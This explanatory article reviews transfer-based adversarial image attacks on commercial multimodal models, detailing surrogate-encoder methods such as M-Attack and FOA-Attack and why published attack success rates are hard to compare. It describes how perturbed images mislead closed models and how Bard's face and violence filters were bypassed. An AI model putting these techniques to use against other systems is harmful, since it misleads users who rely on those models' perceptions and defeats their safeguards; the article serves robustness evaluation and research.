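# Adversarial images against GPT-4o and other commercial multimodal models: success rates and how to compare them

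## Adversarial images, commercial models and the meaning of attack success rate

An adversarial image is a picture slightly altered to make an AI model misread it, while people still see the same scene. For example, a model might describe an elephant when shown an altered photograph of a dog on a lawn. Researchers have known of the effect for more than a decade and first studied it in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Since 2023, much of the work has moved to multimodal models, which accept pictures together with text and answer in prose.

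The multimodal models that most people use are commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The headline figure in studies of attacks on them is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successes. Published rates vary widely. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, reached 22% against Google's chatbot Bard, while Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported more than 90% against GPT-4o. Both teams allowed the same maximum change to a pixel. The later attack is stronger, but the teams also tested different models and defined success differently.

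*V-Attack* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, identified an altered photograph of a dog as a cat after 12 seconds of reasoning. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) altered an image to steer models towards the caption "An elephant with an open mouth lifts his trunk". GPT-4 described the altered image as an elephant partly under water, its trunk raised and playing with bubbles.

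### How a multimodal model reads an image

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

These numbers first go to the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numerical features. Most current encoders are vision transformers. These cut the image into a fixed grid of non-overlapping squares called patches, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, relates the patches to one another, and produces features that represent what the picture shows.

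A small network called the projector then converts the features into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model writes a reply from the converted features and the user's question. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) say in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that most current systems work this way. They add that many models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, an open model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar features. Companies mostly do not disclose what is inside their commercial products.

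In this design the language model works from features and has no separate access to the pixels. If the features of the dog photograph resemble those of an elephant photograph, even a sound language model will write a fluent, confident paragraph about an elephant. These attacks differ from the better-known jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in its input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, built its images using public CLIP models and found that the images also misled closed production models, even after common kinds of image degradation. The study stresses that the attack works entirely on the model's perception and leaves its alignment alone.

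### The perturbation and its budget

Researchers call the change that an attacker adds to the pixels the perturbation. Without a limit on it the exercise would be trivial, since anyone can paste an elephant over a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the most that any single pixel value may change on the scale of 0 to 255. If *x* is the original image and *δ* the perturbation, the altered image is *x* + *δ*, and the rule is

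max |*δᵢ*| ≤ ε, taken over all pixel values *i*.

Mathematicians call this a bound in the L-infinity norm. With ε = 16, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Sixteen is about 6% of the full range of 255. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 16/255.

The rule limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. An attacker may change all 150,528 values by the full allowance, but changing one value in one pixel by 17 breaks the rule. Budgets also differ between studies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used ε = 8 by default, about 3% of the range. Dong and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues all used 16 in their main tests.

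### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as calling a dog a cat. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, so "cat" counts as a failure if the chosen answer was "elephant". Targeted attacks on multimodal models usually start from a source image, which the attacker alters (the dog), and a target image, whose content the attacker wants the model to report (the elephant).

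Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which tested open models, found it much easier to make large models give unrelated replies than to make them give the attacker's chosen reply. A targeted rate of 40% is therefore much harder to achieve than an untargeted rate of 40%, though papers report both as "ASR".

Free text also complicates untargeted attacks. An attacker can defeat a classifier by pushing it away from the one correct label. A photograph has many correct descriptions, so a model pushed away from one may give another. Dong and colleagues had this problem when they attacked the whole chain from image to text, and they had to steer their open models towards a specific wrong sentence, although any wrong description would have counted as a success.

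### Why attacks on closed models rely on transfer

An attacker with full access to a model (white-box access) can compute a gradient. For every pixel value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase would bring the image's features closer to the target's, and how strongly. The attacker moves each value a small step in the helpful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Li and colleagues take 300 steps.

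Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4o, because it requires the model's parameters. An outside attacker can only send an image and read the reply, which leaves two methods of attack.

One approach is a query-based attack, in which the attacker sends the model many variants of an image and learns from the answers which changes help. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) did this with Google Cloud Vision, a service that returned a list of concepts for each picture with their probabilities. The attack kept changes that lowered the probabilities of the original top three concepts, and in one example weapon-related labels replaced labels for camera equipment. The probabilities were useful feedback because even a failed attempt showed whether the attacker was getting closer. A chatbot that answers only in prose gives much coarser feedback, and every query takes time and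 costs money.

The other route is a transfer attack. The attacker picks one or more open models as surrogates, computes the perturbation on them with ordinary gradients, and sends the finished image unchanged to the closed model, the victim. In the targeted case the calculation looks for the perturbation that maximises

cos( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*t*) ), subject to max |*δᵢ*| ≤ ε,

where *f* is the surrogate's vision encoder, *t* is the target image, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The victim appears nowhere in the formula. The attacker is betting that a picture which looks like an elephant to the surrogate will look like one to the victim too. Zhao, Pang and colleagues note that the bet depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Even so, transfer has become the usual method against commercial models. It needs little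 or no feedback from the victim, which Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, give as the reason it is practical at scale.

### AttackVLM and the Bard study

The 2023 paper by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, whose method later authors call AttackVLM, set the pattern for targeted transfer attacks on multimodal models. The team took photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and gave each a randomly chosen caption as its target. They used an image generator to turn the caption into a target picture, then altered the photograph to bring its features closer to those of the picture. This transferred better than matching the photograph directly to the caption's text, and later attacks also matched photographs to target pictures.

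That study attacked only open models and reported no success rate. It measured how closely each reply resembled the target caption, using a similarity score computed with CLIP's text encoders. For the open model MiniGPT-4, the average score was 0.42 with unaltered photographs and 0.52 with transferred images. It rose to 0.61 when the team refined the images further by querying the model under attack, with 100 queries for each estimate of the gradient. Two unrelated sentences score about 0.4, so the gain from transfer is modest, and readers cannot tell from these averages how many images worked.

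A few months later, Dong and colleagues applied the method to a commercial product, Bard, which had just begun to accept images. They took 100 images from a set made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and used three open vision encoders as surrogates (a plain vision transformer, CLIP, and the encoder of BLIP-2). They altered each image, with ε = 16, to move its features as far as possible from their original values. The attack was untargeted, and the test of success was fairly strict. An attack succeeded only if Bard got the main object wrong, so mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects did not count.

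By that test, 22% of the altered images succeeded. For example, Bard mistook a stone castle for two men and a panda's face for a woman's. Bard refused to describe another 5%, compared with 1% of the unaltered images. The alternative attack, which targeted the whole chain from image to text, succeeded only 10% of the time. The paper's suggested explanation is that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do. A side test on just 20 images suggested that using several surrogate encoders helps. Attacks succeeded on 0% to 5% of the images with one encoder, 10% to 15% with two, and 20% with all three.

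The team then showed the same 100 altered pictures to other products. The success rate was 26% on Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V (OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input) and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. With the same images, budget and criterion, success rates ranged from 22% to 86% depending only on the product attacked.

Bard also had filters that blocked pictures of faces and violent or pornographic pictures. In separate attacks on these filters, success meant that Bard described a picture it should have refused. On one set of face photographs the success rate was 8% at ε = 16 and 38% at ε = 32; on another set, with higher resolution, it was 4% and 7%. Against the filter for violent and pornographic content the rate was 36%.

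The group published its code and altered images as *Attack Bard* (2023) and invited others to try the images on other models. Researchers have since used the images to test whether models that reason before answering are harder to fool.

### What the success rate counts

As arithmetic, the measure could hardly be simpler:

ASR = number of successful attempts ÷ number of attempts.

The difficulty is deciding which responses count as successes and which to include in the total. For example, if the Bard figures are shares of all 100 images, leaving out the five refusals would raise the rate only from 22% to 23%. But Bing Chat refused 30% of the altered images because it detected noise in them. Leaving those out would raise its rate from 26% to 37%, making it look much more vulnerable than Bard instead of about equally vulnerable. Both methods are valid. Including refusals measures how often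 an attacker gets a false description out of the product, while excluding them measures how often the product errs when it does answer.

Any published attack success rate depends on at least eight choices: whether the attack is targeted or untargeted, the images, the budget, the question put to the model, the judge used to evaluate the reply, the threshold for success, the number of attempts allowed, and the model version. Three studies with the same budget show how much the other choices can vary.

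| | Dong and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| Images | 100 | 100, with a further run on 1,000 | 1,000 pairs |
| Budget (ε) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Request to the model | Describe the image | Caption the image | Describe it in no more than 25 words |
| Success | Main object named wrongly | Similarity score above 0.3 | Similarity score of 0.5 or more |
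| Victims include | Bard, GPT-4V | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |

The similarity scores in the last two columns come from a language model acting as judge. The victim model describes both the altered image and the target image, and the judge rates how alike the two descriptions are from 0 to 1. GPT-4's description of the elephant in the water shows why the threshold matters. It matches the target caption on the animal and the raised trunk, but omits the open mouth and adds water and bubbles. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the threshold requires only the right subject or every detail.

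The number of attempts is easier to overlook. A multimodal model may give different replies to the same image and question, so a second try can succeed where the first failed. If each try had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who needed one success in three tries would get it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Real tries on the same image are not independent, so the gain is probably smaller, but a success rate based on the best of several replies still measures something different from one based on the first reply.

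The model version is the only choice that researchers do not fully control, because companies update their products, sometimes without changing the name. Dong and colleagues ran all their Bard tests between 10 and 15 September 2023, on the 13 July update, because they expected the model to change. Many companies now offer snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model available through an API. A later team can repeat a test on a snapshot for as long as the company keeps it available.

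## How images built on open models come to fool closed ones

Most transfer attacks since AttackVLM use several surrogates at once and maximise the average similarity between the features of the altered source and those of the target:

(1/*m*) Σⱼ cos( *fⱼ*(*x* + *δ*), *fⱼ*(*t*) ), subject to max |*δᵢ*| ≤ ε.

Here *f*₁ to *fₘ* are the vision encoders of the *m* surrogates, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The methods differ in which parts of the pictures they compare, which features they use and which encoders they include.

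Two explanations are common for why such an image should also fool a model that wasn't used to make it. Jia, Qin and colleagues argue that multimodal models depend on their vision encoders and may inherit their weaknesses. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that every vision model has to identify the main objects in a picture, whatever its training data, so different models should represent those objects in similar ways. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model to check either explanation, so they can only change the surrogates or the objective and see how the victim's replies change.

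### Matching whole images

AttackVLM compares one whole picture with another. Zhao, Pang and colleagues also tried matching the photograph directly to the features of the target caption, which seemed to work far better on the surrogate. With one CLIP encoder, unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.14 to their target captions, and pictures generated from those captions scored 0.31. Altering the photographs to match the generated pictures raised their average similarity to 0.30, while altering them to match the captions raised it to 0.57.

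Yet the images matched to pictures transferred better. The paper's initial reason for doubting the caption objective was earlier research suggesting that such models treat a caption as a bag of words, with little regard for order. The scores are another reason for doubt, since an altered photograph that scores nearly twice as high as a real illustration of the caption has probably exploited a quirk of one encoder that others may not share.

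### Matching random crops

Li, Zhao and colleagues began by examining failed attacks from earlier work. The failed perturbations looked much like uniform noise, with no clear detail. Some of the target models' replies to these images used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract", which suggests that the models had detected a disturbance but no recognisable object.

M-Attack compares parts of images. At each step it takes a new random crop covering at least half of the source image, enlarges it to full size, and moves its features towards those of a new random crop of the target. Most crops include the centre of the picture, so the centre receives the most consistent changes, while the edges collect more varied detail. M-Attack also averages over three CLIP encoders with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. According to the M-Attack paper, small patches contribute fine detail and large patches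 preserve the overall structure.

The team compared this method with whole-image matching, which achieved the highest similarity between the altered source and the target on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. The team attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation fits the surrogates so closely that it works poorly on other models.

In whole-image matching, the same pixels fall into the same patches at every step, so the perturbation can depend on their exact position. Cropping the image and enlarging the crop makes this harder because the pixels fall into different patches each time, and only changes that help in many different views build up.

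Further tests fit this account. Cropping the source image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not. When the crops covered only 10% to 40% of the image, however, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Matching the features of patches

A vision transformer usually produces a list of features for each patch of an image and one more list, the CLS token, that summarises the whole image. AttackVLM and M-Attack use only the CLS token. Jia, Gao and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) that it leaves out local detail that would help the attack transfer. Their method, FOA-Attack, uses the same three encoders as M-Attack but also compares patch features.

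Many patches are nearly redundant, such as those that show only sky. FOA-Attack therefore groups similar patches into a few clusters and represents each cluster by its average features. It then matches the clusters of the altered source with those of the target by optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. If *Xₐ* and *Y_b* are the features of two clusters and *π_ab* is the share of cluster *a* assigned to cluster *b*, the method minimises

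Σ *π_ab* (1 − cos(*Xₐ*, *Y_b*)),

with the shares for each cluster adding up to 1. Suppose the target shows an elephant beside a lake. One cluster may cover the animal and another the water, and the attack has to bring some region of the dog photograph close to each of them.

In a test on 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded on 81 against GPT-4o and M-Attack on 73. Without the patch comparison, FOA-Attack succeeded on 76. But if FOA-Attack fails with three clusters, it runs again with five. With three clusters alone it also succeeded on 76 images, so five of its eight extra successes over M-Attack came from the retry. Adding attempts with eight and then ten clusters raised the total to 84.

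Optimal transport can also force bad matches, because every cluster must have a partner, even a patch of lawn with no counterpart in the target. Jia, Qin and colleagues, who extended FOA-Attack in 2026, warn that such a match may reflect a chance resemblance found only in the surrogate. Their version relaxes this requirement for clusters that match poorly. It also varies the image's brightness and colour balance during the calculation, so that the perturbation depends less on one encoder's visual statistics.

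The same team proved that, for a single optimisation step, optimal transport aligns the image with the target on the victim better than treating all pairs of clusters equally. The proof assumes that changes which improve the correct matches on the surrogate also help on the victim, and help more than changes which improve the wrong matches. The theorem therefore assumes the similarity between surrogate and victim that transfer requires, and cannot show that a particular commercial model has it.

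### Averaging over crops

Random cropping also makes the optimisation noisy. Zhao, Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with M-Attack's, compared the gradients from successive steps in the area that both source crops covered. Over 200 runs, the average cosine similarity was almost zero, so each step's gradient was nearly unrelated to the one before, even though the many shared pixels should have made them similar.

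The team traced part of the problem to the way the encoder divides an image into a grid of patches. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch, and these changes spread as the encoder relates the patches to one another. The gradients also spike sharply at a few pixels, so even similar patterns hardly overlap after a small shift. With the target crop held fixed, the similarity between the gradients of two source crops still fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that does not cut the image into separate patches, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped widely.

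Changing the target crop adds another difficulty, because the target can differ from step to step. One step may aim at a crop filled mostly by the elephant, and the next at one with much more water.

M-Attack can still succeed because the gradients have a small part in common. Zhao, Li and colleagues write the gradient from one crop as *μ* + *ξ*, where *μ* is the direction common to all crops and *ξ* is specific to that crop. Over hundreds of steps the common part adds up, while the crop-specific parts largely cancel. Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, does some of this averaging within each step by using several crops at once. With *K* crops, the variance of the averaged gradient is at most

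*σ*²/*K* + ((*K* − 1)/*K*) *ρσ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance for a single crop and *ρ* is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 28%.

M-Attack-V2 also replaces the large changes to the target crop with mild ones, adds a few similar pictures as extra targets, and keeps a running average of past gradients. The similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2. That is still low, but M-Attack-V2 had a higher success rate after 100 steps than M-Attack had after 500 on all six commercial models in the comparison.

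### Adding encoders trained in other ways

The surrogates in M-Attack and FOA-Attack are all versions of CLIP. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that perturbations built on models trained in only one way overfit the biases of that training. Their method, MPCAttack, combines CLIP with InternVL3, an open multimodal model, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

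MPCAttack scales the features from each of the three models to length one, joins them into one list and computes one cosine similarity, which equals the average of the three separate similarities. More distinctively, its objective also pushes the altered image away from the source, so an image scores better both by looking more like an elephant to the surrogates and by looking less like a dog. The method also uses InternVL3 to describe the source and target in words, and mixes the features of those descriptions into the CLIP part of the comparison.

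In tests, removing any of the three models reduced success, and removing CLIP reduced it most. The paper attributes CLIP's larger effect to the close match between its features and the vision encoders of multimodal models. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer encoder also trained on pictures and text, made the images transfer less well.

MPCAttack changed the encoders and the objective together, so its results alone do not show how much each contributed. Zhao, Li and colleagues later separated the two on GPT-6 Astra:

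| Attack | Surrogate encoders | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | Its own set | 48% |
| M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack's set | 74% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP encoders | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | The same four, plus InternVL3 and DINOv2 | 73% |

M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 26 percentage points when both used the same encoders. Adding two encoders trained in other ways gained 13 points with the attack unchanged.

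### Changing only the surrogates

Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran M-Attack-V2 with just two surrogates at a time, both with the same patch width. They changed the pair between runs but kept the attack method and the victims the same. They tested Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

| Pair of surrogates | Patch width | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
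|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 14 pixels | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| CLIP | 14 pixels | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| CLIP | 16 pixels | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP | 32 pixels | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Claude 3.7 looks almost immune to images built on the 14-pixel CLIP pair, with a success rate of 6% against 94% for GPT-4o. With the 32-pixel pair, the rate on Claude rises to 70%, which narrows the gap to GPT-4o to nine points and makes Claude an easier target than Gemini.

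Patch width seems to matter more here than the kind of training. The DINOv2 and CLIP pairs with 14-pixel patches were trained in very different ways, yet both did well against GPT-4o and badly against Claude. Transfer between open encoders shows a similar pattern. Scores for how well perturbations carried over from one encoder to another were 0.49 and 0.58 between the two CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches, but only 0.21 to 0.37 from encoders with 14-pixel patches to those two.

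Claude 3.7 may therefore use an encoder with large patches, or process images in a way that has a similar effect. This is a guess, since the experiment shows only which surrogates worked.

Earlier studies found the same dependence in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the 32-pixel encoder from M-Attack, success fell from 26% to 3% on Claude but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Removing the 14-pixel encoder instead reduced success on GPT-4o to 66%.

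Jia, Gao and colleagues tested AttackVLM on 1,000 images, using one surrogate model at a time. When the surrogate was a CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on 39.7% of images against GPT-4o and 0.3% against Claude 3.5. With a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, the rates were 5.3% and 4.8%. Depending on the surrogate, GPT-4o therefore looks either more than a hundred times as vulnerable as Claude or about equally vulnerable.

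### Why a low transfer rate does not show robustness

A transfer rate measures two things at once: how vulnerable the victim is, and how well the surrogates match it. Suppose that the images, budget and test of success are fixed. The victim's vulnerability can then be defined as the share of images for which at least one permitted perturbation would succeed. Every success of a particular attack identifies one such image, so

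success rate of any one attack ≤ vulnerability of the victim.

Apart from errors by the judge and random variation in the replies, the success rate is a lower bound on the victim's vulnerability. A high rate shows that the victim is vulnerable, while a low rate may mean that it is robust or only that the attacker chose unsuitable surrogates. For Claude 3.7, 6% and 70% are both valid lower bounds, but the 6% figure is of very little use in judging the model's robustness.

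A fairer comparison uses the highest success rate against each victim model across several sets of surrogates. Across the four surrogate pairs, the highest rates were 96% for GPT-4o, 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for Claude 3.7. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude is 26 percentage points by this measure, down from 88 with the 14-pixel CLIP pair. The remaining gap may exist because Claude is harder to fool, or because a better surrogate for it exists outside the four pairs.

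Zhao, Li and colleagues computed each M-Attack-V2 perturbation without using replies from the victim models, but they did use those replies to choose the surrogate encoders. They tested different combinations on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then picked the most balanced set of four. That set reached 67% on Claude, although another combination reached 73%.

Because outsiders must rely on surrogates, a low transfer rate does indicate how dangerous a particular attack is at a given time. But the protection may not last, since an attacker can download other encoders and try again. Adding two encoders raised M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73% without any change to the victim model. It would be stronger evidence of robustness if attacks that use the victim's own gradients also failed, but only the company, or testers it gives access to, can run those attacks on a closed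 model.

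## Reported success rates against GPT-4o

The best-known success rate against GPT-4o is 95%, which Li, Zhao and colleagues reported for M-Attack. Four later studies tested M-Attack on GPT-4o with the same perturbation budget and reported success rates from 3% to 91%. Most of this spread comes from differences in which images the studies used and how they defined success, but some remains unexplained.

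### M-Attack's main experiment

Li, Zhao and colleagues took 100 photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition set, which Dong and colleagues had used against Bard. They resized the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, paired each with a target image, and ran M-Attack for 300 steps with ε = 16. They counted an attack as successful if a language model gave the descriptions of the altered and target images a similarity score above 0.3.

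The team ran four earlier attacks in the same way:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best of three surrogates) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

AdvDiffVLM makes the adversarial image with an image generator, and SSA-CWA is the method from the Bard study. AnyAttack trains a network on a very large image collection, and the trained network can then produce perturbations almost instantly.

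The weakest results serve as a rough control, because every attack would appear to succeed fairly often if the judge often scored unrelated pictures above 0.3. AdvDiffVLM's success rate of 2% suggests that chance agreement explains only about two of M-Attack's 95 successes on GPT-4o.

But a reply could count as a success without describing the target accurately. The team labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o check which of them the reply contained, allowing for similar words. This measure is the keyword matching rate (KMR). With M-Attack, 82% of GPT-4o's replies matched at least one keyword, 54% matched at least half, and 13% matched them all. At least 13 of the 95 successes therefore matched no keyword.

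The success rate also depends on the number of steps the attack runs and on the step size, which limits how far each pixel value can move per step. Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.25 lowered success on GPT-4o to 71%, while increasing it to 2 raised success to 97%. Running 200 extra steps brought the rate close to 100%. The team's main experiment on Claude 3.5 used a step size of 0.75, which gave 29%, compared with 26% at a step size of 1.

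The paper's title gives a success rate of "over 90%", and Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the claim when they presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. In their own experiments, M-Attack exceeded 90% on GPT-4o only in the smaller sample. They measured 86.8% on 1,000 images with the threshold still at 0.3.

### The same attack in later studies

Each of the four later studies introduced a new attack and used M-Attack as a baseline. Jia, Gao and colleagues introduced FOA-Attack, and Li, Xu and colleagues introduced MPCAttack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced PRAF-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for single perturbations that each work on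 many photographs.

The table gives the success rates of M-Attack and AnyAttack against GPT-4o in these studies and in the M-Attack paper. "Model's description" means a language model compared GPT-4o's reply with GPT-4o's description of the target image.

| Study | Source images | ε | Threshold | Judge and reference | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | 100, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.3 | Model's description | 95% | 42% |
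| Li, Zhao and colleagues | 1,000, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.3 | Model's description | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | 1,000, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.5 | Model's description | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Jia, Gao and colleagues | 1,000, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.3 | Model's description | 86.8% | 40.8% |
| Jia, Gao and colleagues | 1,000, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.5 | Model's description | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Jia, Gao and colleagues | 100, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.5 | Model's description | 73% | Not tested |
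| Li, Xu and colleagues | 1,000, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.5 | Model's description | 57.6% | 0.8% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 1,000, Flickr30K | 16 | 0.5 | Language model, human captions | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 1,187, MME | 16 | None | Yes-or-no answer, no judge | 53.7% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.5 | Model's description | 68.1% | 0.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | 20 for each of 100 targets, NIPS 2017 | 16 | 0.3 | Model's description | 91.2% | 6.2% |
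| Lu and colleagues | 30 new ones for each of the same targets | 16 | 0.3 | Model's description | 3.4% | 6.1% |

The 3.4% in the last row comes from a use M-Attack was not designed for. M-Attack fits a perturbation to a particular photograph, but Lu and colleagues added the finished perturbations to other photographs. The rate was 91.2% on the photographs used to compute the perturbations.

### Why M-Attack's rate falls from 95% to 10%

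Without that reuse of perturbations, M-Attack's lowest rate is 9.7%, on Flickr30K. The success rate falls from 95% to 9.7% across these changes to the test.

The success rate falls from 95% on 100 images to 86.8% on 1,000. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because if the true rate were 86.8%, a random sample of 100 images would produce 95 or more successes less than 1% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues seem to have compared crop sizes and step sizes on the same 100 images, so they may have chosen settings that suit those images particularly well.

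Jia, Gao and colleagues found a similar gap at the higher threshold of 0.5, with success rates of 73% on 100 randomly chosen images and 60.3% on all 1,000. Their own attack also did better on the small sample, succeeding on 81% of images compared with 75.1% of the full set. They do not explain why the rates were higher on the small sample.

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the success rate by another 25 points, from 86.8% to 61.4%. This part of the fall is the best supported, because the attack and the 1,000 images don't change, and Jia, Gao and colleagues measured almost the same drop, from 86.8% to 60.3%.

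At a threshold of 0.5, success rates on 1,000 NIPS 2017 images still range from 57.6% (Li, Xu and colleagues) to 68.1% (Wang and colleagues). A 10-point gap is too large to be chance with samples of this size. The prompts can't explain it either, because both teams asked GPT-4o for one sentence of no more than 20 words and gave their judges identical instructions.

Other differences between the studies could explain the gap in success rates. The teams may have used different target images or different language models as judges. They may also have tested different versions of GPT-4o, since both list the model only by that name. Neither study includes an experiment that separates these possible causes.

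The largest drop, 48 points, comes with the change from NIPS 2017 images to Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Li, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's replies with these captions rather than with GPT-4o's description of the target. They suggest that success was rare because the five captions describe different aspects of a picture, and a single reply may not cover them all.

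They also seem to have scored each caption separately, since the exact rate of 9.72% would mean 97.2 successes in 1,000 images but equals 486 successes in 5,000 comparisons. If so, an altered image could succeed against one caption and fail against the other four.

The team's untargeted results suggest that the captions are only part of the explanation. An untargeted attack succeeded if the reply scored below 0.5 against the description of the source image. M-Attack's untargeted rate on GPT-4o fell from 91.7% on the NIPS 2017 images to 36.6% on Flickr30K, so in most Flickr30K comparisons the reply still matched the original photograph. The rate should have risen if the only problem were that human captions are hard to match.

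AnyAttack's results support the same conclusion. Its images seldom misled GPT-4o, and the model's replies to them matched the source captions in 83% of the Flickr30K comparisons, so accurate descriptions usually pass the test. M-Attack seems to have had much less effect on these photographs, and Li, Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

Their third collection, MME, pairs pictures with yes-or-no questions. The team showed GPT-4o each altered image and asked a question whose correct answer for the target image was yes. M-Attack succeeded on 53.7% of the images. This test needs no judge, but yes may also be the correct answer for the source image. Without the share of yes answers for the unaltered photographs, it is unclear how many of these successes the attack caused.

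### Conflicting results for older attacks

AnyAttack's reported success rate on GPT-4o ranges from 0.8% to 42%. Much of this variation comes from the success threshold. In tests both by Li, Zhao and colleagues and by Jia, Gao and colleagues, the rate fell from about 41% to 8.2% when the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

It cannot explain the rest. At 0.5, Li, Xu and colleagues reported a rate of 0.8% for AnyAttack and Wang and colleagues reported 0.9%, about a tenth of the rate in the two earlier papers. At 0.3, Lu and colleagues measured 6.2%, about a seventh of the earlier figure. All of these tests used NIPS 2017 images and a budget of 16.

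One possible cause is that teams used differently trained versions of the network that produces AnyAttack's perturbations. Its developers train it on a general image collection and then fine-tune it for a particular dataset, and results could vary widely depending on that training. None of the later papers discusses the discrepancy.

The results for AttackVLM, the 2023 method that matches whole images, conflict even more. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 2% on GPT-4o, and Jia, Gao and colleagues measured 69.9%, although both used the same CLIP encoder as the surrogate, the same budget and a threshold of 0.3. The first test used 100 images and the second 1,000, but sample size cannot account for a gap of 68 points. Again, neither paper explains the difference.

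M-Attack appears to be a smaller advance over AttackVLM in some tests than in others. In its own paper, M-Attack beat AttackVLM by 93 percentage points, and the best earlier attack was AnyAttack, with a 42% success rate. In the tests by Jia, Gao and colleagues, M-Attack beat AttackVLM by only 17 points, and AttackVLM was far ahead of AnyAttack.

Keyword matching does not settle the conflict. For GPT-4o, the keyword rates that Jia, Gao and colleagues list for M-Attack and all the older attacks are identical to those in the M-Attack paper, so the team probably copied them rather than measuring them again. In both papers, AttackVLM matches at least one keyword only 7% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a 69.9% success rate.

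Lu and colleagues appear to have replicated M-Attack's results. On the photographs that M-Attack used in its calculation, 81.7% of GPT-4o's replies matched at least one of three keywords, 59.5% matched at least two, and 18.6% matched all three. These rates are close to the original 82%, 54% and 13%.

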